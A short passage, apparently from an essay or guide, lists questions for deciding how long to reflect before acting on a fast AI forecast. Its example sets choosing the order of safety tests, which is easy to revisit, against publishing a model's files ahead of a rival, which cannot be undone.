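3. **Can the user reverse the action?** If so, a quick trial may teach more than a long review. If not, the user should wait longer and decide beforehand what evidence would cancel the plan.
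4. **Does a rival gain while the user reflects?** If not, the user can spend all the time saved on review. If so, it can prepare while it waits, or make the wait depend on what the rival does.

The answers depend on the decision as well as the tool. A developer could safely use an instant forecaster to choose which safety test to run first, because it can still run the others afterwards. Deciding whether to publish a model's files before a rival does is riskier, because the developer can't take the files back once people have downloaded them. The forecast may still be useful for that decision, but the developer should finish its tests before acting on it.
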